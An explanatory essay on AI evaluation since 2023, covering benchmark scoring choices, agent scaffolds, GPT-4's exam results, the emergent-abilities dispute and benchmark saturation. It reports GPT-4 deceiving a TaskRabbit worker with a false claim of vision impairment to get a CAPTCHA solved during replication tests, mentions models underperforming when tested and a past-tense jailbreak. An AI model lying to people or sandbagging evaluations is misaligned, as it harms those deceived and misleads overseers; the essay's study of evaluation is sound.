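# Whether AI systems since 2023 have outpaced their evaluation, and why benchmark scores differ from real-world capability

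## Benchmarks, capability and deployed systems

AI evaluation is the practice of finding out, mostly by testing, what an AI system can do and how it behaves. It drew wide attention in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and other companies followed with language models that could write, program and pass exams. Since then, people have argued about whether capable systems were appearing faster than anyone could evaluate them, and about how informative test scores are. The two arguments are connected because a developer can publish dozens of scores on the day it releases a model, but people still won't know what the model can do if the scores are a poor guide to what happens in use.

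Most of the scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

### Why developers have to test their own models

Nobody decides what a language model will do in the way a programmer decides what a spreadsheet will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build these models. In pre-training, the developer has a neural network repeatedly predict the next word in an immense quantity of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. After weeks or months, the result is a base model that has learned grammar, facts and some programming, because all of these help it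 predict text. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into something people can use by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code.

Developers never write down a list of the abilities a model should have. Training improves a number that only partly reflects what the developer wants, which is an accurate, helpful product. Overall performance tends to improve steadily as training runs grow, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. For now, developers have to test a new model to find out whether it can do a particular task.

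Results also depend on how the developer tries to get the model to do a task, as the addition example shows. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training. A tester who does too little of it may record a failure where the model could have succeeded.

### A multiple-choice question, from prompt to score

MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was one of the standard tests of 2023. One of its questions is "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?", and the correct answer of the four options is that the crisis damaged support for the American economic model. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, published by Hugging Face in 2023, explains why marking such questions is harder than it looks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available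 models, ran a public ranking on which Meta's model LLaMA scored far below the figure in Meta's own paper. Several groups had written programs to run MMLU, and the ranking used a different one from Meta. Hugging Face compared three of these programs.

The tester first has to word the prompt. The original program, from the Berkeley group that built MMLU, opens with a line naming the subject and then gives the question. HELM, a Stanford program, also puts "Question:" before the question. The Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, left out the subject line and put "Choices:" before the options. The tester also decides whether to show worked examples. A language model continues text, so after a bare question it may well produce something other than an answer letter. All three programs therefore put five solved questions before the real one.

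Then comes the rule for reading off an answer. A language model's raw output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The Berkeley program looks only at the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the highest, even if the model would rather have written something else entirely. HELM takes the text the model actually produces, so a stray word counts as wrong. The Harness compared whole answers, letter and wording together. For an option made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ it computed

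log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ),

where each probability takes into account the prompt and the tokens before it, and it picked the option with the highest total. Since a probability below one has a negative logarithm, long options start at a disadvantage, and the tester has to decide whether to divide by n to correct for that.

These are the scores that Hugging Face obtained for four of its models, as the share of questions right:

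| Model | Berkeley program | HELM | Harness (early 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

Random guessing would give 0.25. LLaMA-65B scores 15 points lower under the Harness and falls behind Falcon-40B, which it beats under the other two programs. GPT-NeoX-20B scores higher under the Harness, so the Harness does not lower every model's score. The Harness differed from the other programs in both wording and scoring rule, and these figures do not separate the two effects. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) likewise found that models' rankings on multiple-choice tests were highly sensitive to small details of the set-up.

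Some of these problems have faded. Recent models write out their reasoning and end with a letter, which a program extracts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, varied the prompt and the temperature (how randomly the model chooses each token) on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80%, and its scores varied about as much when Epoch repeated the same set-up. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, has since dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index, in September, because the benchmark was saturated, meaning that the best models all scored near the top of the scale.

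Testers still have to make these choices. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, as of November 2026 Artificial Analysis gives models instructions without worked examples, sets the temperature to 0 for models that answer directly and usually 0.6 for models that reason first, and generally counts only first attempts, averaging over repeats where there are any. It also retries up to 30 times when a connection fails. How testers handle such failures can affect scores. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models return errors or cut answers short, and a tester who marks these as wrong lowers the model's score for a fault in the hosting. Many testers do not report their prompt or temperature, which, Epoch AI notes, makes it hard to work out why two published scores for the same model differ.

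### A coding task, from prompt to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in which a model has to fix a program's login check that accepts blank passwords. The tester prepares an instruction, a computing environment containing the faulty code, and a test script. Epoch AI describes the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a widely used coding benchmark, as folders with exactly these three parts.

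A model on its own only produces text, so the tester puts it in a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, and the model replies with a command, such as opening a file. The scaffold runs the command and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit. A model in a scaffold that takes actions towards a goal over many steps is called an agent. When the agent stops, the tests try to log in with an empty password and with a missing one. The agent passes if the program refuses both. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that draws on real bug reports, works in much the same way, but also requires that the repair not break anything that worked before.

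Testers have much more to decide here than in a multiple-choice test, starting with the scaffold. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. A standard scaffold is enough for ranking models. Measuring the most that current AI can do requires the best commercial scaffolds, which makes the results somewhat less comparable.

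The test machine also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that changed only the memory and processor allowance, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. The score rose by 6 percentage points between the strictest setting and no limit. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent solved more tasks because it could use methods that needed more resources. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before starting on the problem. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed, so which kind of model scores better depends on the machine. The Terminal-Bench team used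 Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0, which allows eight hours for every task.

An agent's results also vary from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points, which may be due to chance if each task was run only once.

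Finally, benchmarks themselves can be faulty. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they repaired the tasks, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking hardly changed. The original scores had therefore ranked the agents fairly well but understated how many tasks some of them could do. Some defects are simple omissions. Anthropic gives the example of instructions that ask for a script without saying where to save it, when the grader checks only one location. Other defects appear when an agent finds a solution the test's author did not anticipate. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected answer.

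### Score, capability and performance in use

People often confuse a model's benchmark score, its capability and the performance of a deployed system. A score is the share of a particular set of tasks that a grader marked as passed when the model ran in a particular scaffold on a particular machine. A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools, budget and number of attempts, including on tasks outside the test. A deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, software and users, and its performance is the result of their interaction.

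A benchmark score is not a direct measure of capability. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates this with mazes. A system that solves 80% of a set of mazes would score higher on smaller ones without being any more capable. Reporting the largest maze it can reliably solve is a claim about capability, and it holds whichever mazes are in the set. This takes more work, since the tester has to understand what makes a maze hard. Sometimes there may be no clear boundary. Burden imagines a chess program that beats a world champion but loses to an amateur, and it is not obvious what "good at chess" would mean for such a program. Language models raise the same difficulty because they can fail at tasks that look easy while succeeding at hard ones.

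It is just as uncertain how a model's capability will carry over to a deployed system. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Any of these additions can change what the user gets, and so can further training that barely changes benchmark scores. In one experiment they cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

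Burden argues that evaluation is fundamentally prediction, because a tester who declares a system fit for use is forecasting how it will perform on new tasks. This seems right, and it explains how a score can be exact and repeatable but still of little help. The tester may have measured something other than the ability the benchmark's name suggests (a failure of construct validity), or measured the right ability in conditions unlike those in which the system will be used.

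### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. One reason they give is that a model can often use a shortcut to find the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Another is that testers cannot foresee everything users will do. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

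Bengio and colleagues mostly describe systems doing better in tests than in practice, though they note that models in some experiments have performed below their ability when tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates. A score can be too high because developers can train on any task precise enough to be marked automatically. It can be too low because an agent that could have done the work ran into a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it could call a service.

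Even a sound test can produce a score that is too high for one use and too low for another. For example, an agent might succeed at a task on 75% of single tries, with each try independent of the others. Anthropic calculates that a company that needs the agent to succeed for three customers in a row will get that result only about 42% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success will get it within three tries about 98% of the time.

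## What was known and unknown about language models in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and most of what outsiders knew about it that day came from the company's roughly hundred-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Newer models have long since surpassed the results in the report. It is now of historical interest because it shows how much a leading developer could say about its own model and how much it chose to withhold.

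OpenAI gave GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, a range of exams written for people. It then estimated the percentile that each model would have reached among human candidates. These are some of the results:

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for new US lawyers) | ~90th | ~10th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | ~88th | ~40th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | ~99th | ~63rd |
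| GRE Writing | ~54th | ~54th |
| AP English Literature (advanced high school) | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| AMC 12 (the same, for older pupils) | 45th–66th | 4th–8th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4's exam results would be very odd for a person. It beat almost everyone on the verbal exam but did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing exams. It did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 in the mathematics contest for younger pupils and far better in the one for older pupils, though OpenAI had to extrapolate the percentiles for both contests and warned that they were very uncertain.

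GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, against 48.1%. On problems from the practice site Leetcode, it solved 31 of 41 easy ones but only 3 of 45 hard ones, and it ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces. A programmer could not easily judge from these results whether GPT-4 would be useful, because they varied widely and none measured a programmer's ordinary work. OpenAI wrote that the model was less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios and still made up facts.

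OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute or training method, or how it had assembled the training data. It cited competition and safety, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason. The missing data made the scores harder to interpret. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a sceptical paper from that summer, argues that without the training data nobody can tell whether a model has learned how to solve a problem or is retrieving the answer from memory. OpenAI had checked its training data for exam questions and, where it found any, reported the lower of the scores with and without them, but outsiders could not verify this.

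### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI did know some things about GPT-4 before it had finished training the model. During training, developers track the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction therefore has a loss near zero. Researchers had already noticed that loss falls along a smooth curve as training runs grow:

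L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here C is the amount of computing, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used. OpenAI fitted this curve to much smaller models, some trained with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI extended the curve and very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

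A loss figure is of little use to someone who wants to know what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems. This time the smooth curve was in the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where E is the average over a set of problems and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult smaller models found them, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The prediction it published in full, for the third-easiest group, was very close. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

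This was impressive, but OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It could therefore forecast how much better GPT-4 would be at tasks that small models already solved occasionally, but it could not forecast performance on tasks that every small model always failed.

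Simple extrapolation could also get the direction of change wrong. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had performed worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that certain capabilities remained hard to predict, and it published no advance forecast for any of the exams, including the bar exam.

### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's bar exam score became its most famous result and was also its least documented. The exam's 400 points are split evenly between multiple-choice questions and essays. OpenAI reported a score of 298, which it said was in the top 10% of test-takers. It gave no source for that percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles.

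Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, a paper that first came out in May 2023, went looking for one. The researchers who had run the simulated exam for OpenAI mentioned in a footnote that they had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts online come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. However, most people who take the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July, and repeaters score much lower than people taking it for the first time. Martínez worked out where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

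| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Candidates who passed | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

The July figure comes directly from another Illinois chart. For the last two rows, Martínez had to build a distribution. First-time candidates averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the essays to match, so the average for the whole exam should be about 287.6. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and inferred its width from the share of first-time candidates who pass in New York. On this curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. So 69 of every 100 candidates pass, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of those 69, or 45%.

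The right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time candidates seem the fairest comparison for a claim about "test-takers", and people who passed are a better one for a claim about lawyers. The researchers behind the original simulation rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The estimates for first-time and successful candidates rest on assumptions about the curve, but the July estimate needs no such curve and is already more than 20 points below the figure OpenAI advertised.

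Martínez also checked the score itself and replicated the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 answering 75.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original trials. The essay score was more doubtful because the original graders were lawyers without training as bar examiners, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland. Official graders use a detailed marking guide and first practise on a common set of essays so that they mark consistently. Even so, GPT-4 very probably deserved to pass. It had 158 points from multiple choice, so it needed only 112 from the essays to reach 270, and Martínez estimated that only about 4% of first-time candidates score below that on the essays.

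GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. When Martínez just asked it to answer each question, it got 70.9% right. With solved examples and a carefully worded prompt, it got 79.5%, which would raise it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half. So even after choosing a comparison group, someone could have reported very different percentiles for the same model. None of these percentiles would have measured how well GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job, which rarely involves answering multiple-choice questions about general law.

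### Capability overhang and the lack of a good test

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about the abilities that nobody had thought to test than about those the exams covered. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted eight days after GPT-4's release, Clark wrote that the model had a "capability overhang", meaning abilities that nobody, including its developer, had yet discovered. He thought that people would discover them collectively over the coming years, and that until then no one could know all the ways the model might be misused.

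*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists several methods of prompting models in the GPT-3 family. Researchers published these methods only in 2022, two years after GPT-3 itself. One was step-by-step prompting, which made large models much better at mathematical word problems without retraining. A tester using only the methods available in 2020 would have missed this improvement.

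By autumn, people inside the laboratories were also saying openly that they lacked a good test. In *Intelligence Testing*, an October 2023 interview in the magazine Asterisk, Bowman and Schiefer discussed how Anthropic evaluated its models. Bowman, who had helped create several standard benchmarks, knew of no test that met all three of his criteria: it should not be saturated, its scores should rise and fall with a model's usefulness as a general-purpose tool, and different laboratories should be able to compare their results.

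These conditions conflict. Laboratories can compare scores if they all use the same questions and marking rule, as they do with MMLU. But such questions are often very different from the tasks people want a model for, and models were nearing the maximum score on some of them. GPT-4 already scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, when OpenAI released the model.

To get closer to real use, Anthropic paid contractors to chat with its models. The contractors chose the better of two replies to each message, and Anthropic turned their choices into a score. OpenAI did something similar with 5,214 prompts from its own users, and found that people preferred GPT-4's reply to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. This was probably the most useful number in the GPT-4 technical report for existing customers deciding whether to switch. But it depended on OpenAI's users and OpenAI's instructions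 to the people judging, so it could not be compared with a figure from Anthropic. When their own team failed to find an ability in a model, Bowman and Schiefer were not very confident that the model lacked it.

### ARC Evals' test of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. The team looked for a dangerous ability, which was surviving and spreading without human help. It put GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The team wanted to know whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down.

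According to OpenAI's account, GPT-4 could not replicate autonomously in testing, though it did manage parts of some tasks. In the best-known case, it got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment.

OpenAI described the result as preliminary. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), which might have improved its performance, and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require the team to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 before this had happened.

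At the end of the year, the team published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which tested agents on tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new problems. The released GPT-4 was still a long way from spreading on its own, so the original conclusion held. But it completed three tasks that the early version had not, which confirms that a test of an early version could understate the capabilities of the model released to the public.

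Schiefer, who had worked on similar tests of Anthropic's models, concluded from the team's work that the models of 2023 had great trouble completing even five steps in a row. They got confused or forgot what they were trying to do. Bowman added that this depended heavily on the task, since a model could keep going for a very long time in a simple board game. The number of steps in a task was also central to a broader argument about whether new abilities appear without warning.

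### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues had started that argument in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. As model size increases, test scores for such an ability stay near the level of guessing, then rise steeply. For example, GPT-3 models got almost nothing right on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), when their scores jumped. With Google's LaMDA, the jump came at 68 billion. On MMLU, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

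If abilities do arrive like this, a developer cannot predict what the next model will do by studying the current one. Wei and colleagues give an example of how this misled people. GPT-3 failed a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its full 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google later passed the test with PaLM, a larger model of broadly the same kind, with 540 billion parameters.

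In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a much less dramatic explanation. They argued that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring rule produces the jump. Their starting point is the smooth fall in loss that OpenAI also relied on. Suppose that a model with N parameters has a loss per token of (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Loss is −log p, so the probability of getting one token right is

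p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises gradually towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and the marker gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^L.

A task of ten steps shows how much difference this makes:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
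| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

On a task that requires ten correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes the score for the whole task, but a smaller improvement, from 0.90 to 0.99, raises the score from 0.35 to 0.90. Grading only complete answers therefore hides steady progress that counting wrong steps would reveal, and then shows a sudden jump. A small test can make this worse by hiding a model's ability entirely, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each question will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

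Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule caused the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores. When they gave partial credit for answers with some correct digits, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but used many more questions, even the small models scored better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the abilities others had called emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks if the model rates the right option most likely and nothing otherwise. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

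The formula is a simplification because, as the paper acknowledges, errors are not independent. But the pattern it predicts matches the arithmetic results well. It also helps explain why OpenAI could forecast performance on HumanEval. The logarithm of p^L is L × log p, so taking logarithms undoes the repeated multiplication that makes the raw score rise sharply.

### What the scoring explanation leaves open

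In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual improvement, and that loss on six emergent tasks was falling while scores were still near chance. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer with every token correct. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking also has a threshold, since the probability a model gives to the right option can rise for a long time before that option becomes the most likely one.

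Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports other objections. Wei objected that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, which seems correct for users. If a company needs all ten steps of a task done correctly, a model that is 90% accurate per step will fail most of the time and one that is 99% accurate will usually succeed, even if the underlying progress was smooth. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that the paper does not explain how to predict which scoring rules will show a sudden improvement, or when. A forecaster would need to know how many steps a task has and how accurate the next model will be at each of them, and for real jobs, unlike arithmetic problems, usually nobody knows either.

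Some jumps also survive a change of scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested copies of models saved at different stages of training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark. Besides marking answers right or wrong, they used two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. On all three measures, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the Brier score removed the jumps for LaMDA on BIG-Bench, so whether jumps survive seems to depend on the models and tasks.

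More recent work suggests that chance also affects whether and when a model gains an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open models, using ten copies of each size that differed in their random starting point. It recorded when each copy first gave the correct answer as its most likely next token. This measure is a threshold, so it cannot show whether the underlying change was sudden. Larger models reached the threshold earlier on average, but copies of the same size reached it at quite different times, and some of the smallest never did. A developer who trains one very large model sees only one of the possible outcomes, and cannot assume that a particular ability will appear when expected.

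The scoring explanation accounts for many of the jumps that alarmed people in 2022, especially in arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers. It also gives developers a good reason to record partial success. But it did not allow anyone in 2023 to predict which abilities a new model would have.

### Were people missing abilities or exaggerating them?

With so little settled, well-informed people came to opposite conclusions about the same model. Shortly after GPT-4's release, a team at Microsoft led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on experiments with an early version. The team thought standard benchmarks were a poor way to explore such a model, so it made up new tasks in fields from mathematics to law. It concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be considered an early and incomplete form of general intelligence.

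Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought people were reading far too much into the scores. They argued that professional exams reward subject knowledge, which models have in abundance, and neglect the skills that professionals use at work. They also suspected that GPT-4 had seen some of the coding problems it was tested on during training. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to naming benchmarks after general abilities, because beating people on such a test is different from beating them at the ability, as Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. In a 2023 article in Science, Mitchell and colleagues added that an average score hides where a system succeeds and where it fails.

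Some of the experiments that Ananya describes support the sceptics. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and colleagues had GPT-4 and earlier models multiply numbers. The models were perfect with one- and two-digit numbers but got almost nothing right with four and five digits, roughly as one would expect if small errors compound over many steps. But some correct answers came with wrong intermediate steps, which suggests that the models had memorised those answers. The formula p^L assumes that a model reaches the right answer by getting each part right, which was evidently not always the case.

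Another experiment doesn't clearly support either side. Researchers asked GPT-4 to add numbers in ordinary base ten and in base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. It did far better in base ten, so its skill at addition was narrower than an ordinary test would suggest. But it also beat chance in base nine, which is hard to explain by memory alone.

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, proposed a way of making such disagreements more precise. They treat a capability as a source of acceptable answers, and an evaluator as a procedure that asks questions and then accepts or rejects whatever is answering. A model g passes for the real capability μ, as far as an evaluator e is concerned, if

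|Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]| ≤ ε

for some small ε. A model can meet this condition for one evaluator and fail it for another that asks better questions, so a claim that a model can reason, or add, is incomplete until someone specifies who is asking and how. GPT-4 could pass for competent at addition with an examiner who used only ordinary sums, and be found out by one who switched to base nine. Much the same happened to people who used it for their jobs: in an experiment with management consultants later in 2023, GPT-4 improved their work on some tasks and led many of them to a wrong answer on another.

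## Whether models arrived faster than tests could be built and run

Whether AI models arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them depends on how fast models improve, how fast researchers build tests compared with how fast models reach top scores on them, and how long evaluators get with each model. Testers with six months of access would still learn little if all the available tests were too easy, as would a team with an excellent test that got the model only two days before release.

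Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, concludes that AI progress is outpacing evaluations. Most of its evidence is about how quickly models reach high scores on new benchmarks.

### How long benchmarks last

Researchers released three ambitious benchmarks in late 2023. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and at first the best model fixed about 2% of them. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that people from other fields mostly get wrong even with a search engine. GPT-4 got about 39% right, where guessing gives 25%. GAIA consists of questions that an AI assistant can answer only by browsing the web, reading files and combining what it finds. GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15% correctly, while people answered 92% correctly.

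GPQA has worn out. Stanford HAI puts expert performance on the Diamond subset at 81.2%. OpenAI's o3 passed that in late 2024 with 87.7%, and the best score reached 93% in 2025. The subset has only 198 questions, so chance has a large effect on small differences. If we treat the questions as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a score s on n questions (the typical size of the chance error) is

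√(s(1 − s)/n),

which comes to 1.8 percentage points here. A rival to the model with 93% would need about 97% before the difference passed the usual 95% test of statistical significance. When Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark, it was not quite three years old.

Most developers now report results on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, although some of its tests still reject correct repairs. In February 2026 the best model solved 76.8% of it using a standard scaffold. Stanford HAI writes that performance rose to "close to 100%" in 2025, but that figure is relative to a human baseline, not the share of problems solved.

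Agent benchmarks of GAIA's kind still left some room in 2025, when agents failed roughly one attempt in three. These are some of the newer benchmarks that Stanford HAI tracks:

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (ordinary tasks on a computer) | about 12% | 66.3% (2025) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 20% (February 2025) | 77.3% (early 2026) |
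| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | under 10% (2024) | 38.3% (2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | near 0% (2024) | 31.3% (end of 2025) |

Stanford HAI's own figures don't quite support its claim that models now saturate within months tests that were supposed to last for years. After a year, models still hadn't reached most of the score range on Humanity's Last Exam, and elsewhere Stanford HAI says that harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years". The best example of a short-lived test is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles introduced in 2025, on which a Google model scored 84.6% by February 2026. All these scores date from early 2026 or before, and several generations of models have come out since.

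New questions do not solve the problem if they are no harder than the old ones. MathArena tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, so the models are unlikely to have seen the problems in training. Accuracy still rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how many benchmarks have worn out. They studied 60 text benchmarks, chosen largely from those that major developers report most often. For each one they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. Their index is

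S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE,

where s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them:

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/m).

If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.01 to 0.3 as low.

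The obvious value for m is n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead. Some of their benchmarks have a few dozen questions and others several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would almost always look unsaturated. This choice matters a great deal. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 93% and the fifth scores 90%:

| Value of m | SE | R | S | Category |
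|---|---|---|---|---|
| √500, or about 22 | 8.3 points | 0.36 | 0.88 | High saturation |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 1.70 | 0.055 | Low saturation |

The models have the same scores in both rows. Using √500 amounts to treating a 500-question exam as a 22-question quiz.

Neither category describes this benchmark well. With all 500 questions, the gap is 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 95% level. So the index rates the benchmark's saturation as low even though the benchmark cannot reliably separate its top models. With √500 instead, a benchmark would still count as highly saturated if the gap were five points, which would be significant in an ordinary test. Both versions also treat the models as if they had answered different questions. Since they answer the same ones, comparing them question by question would usually detect smaller differences.

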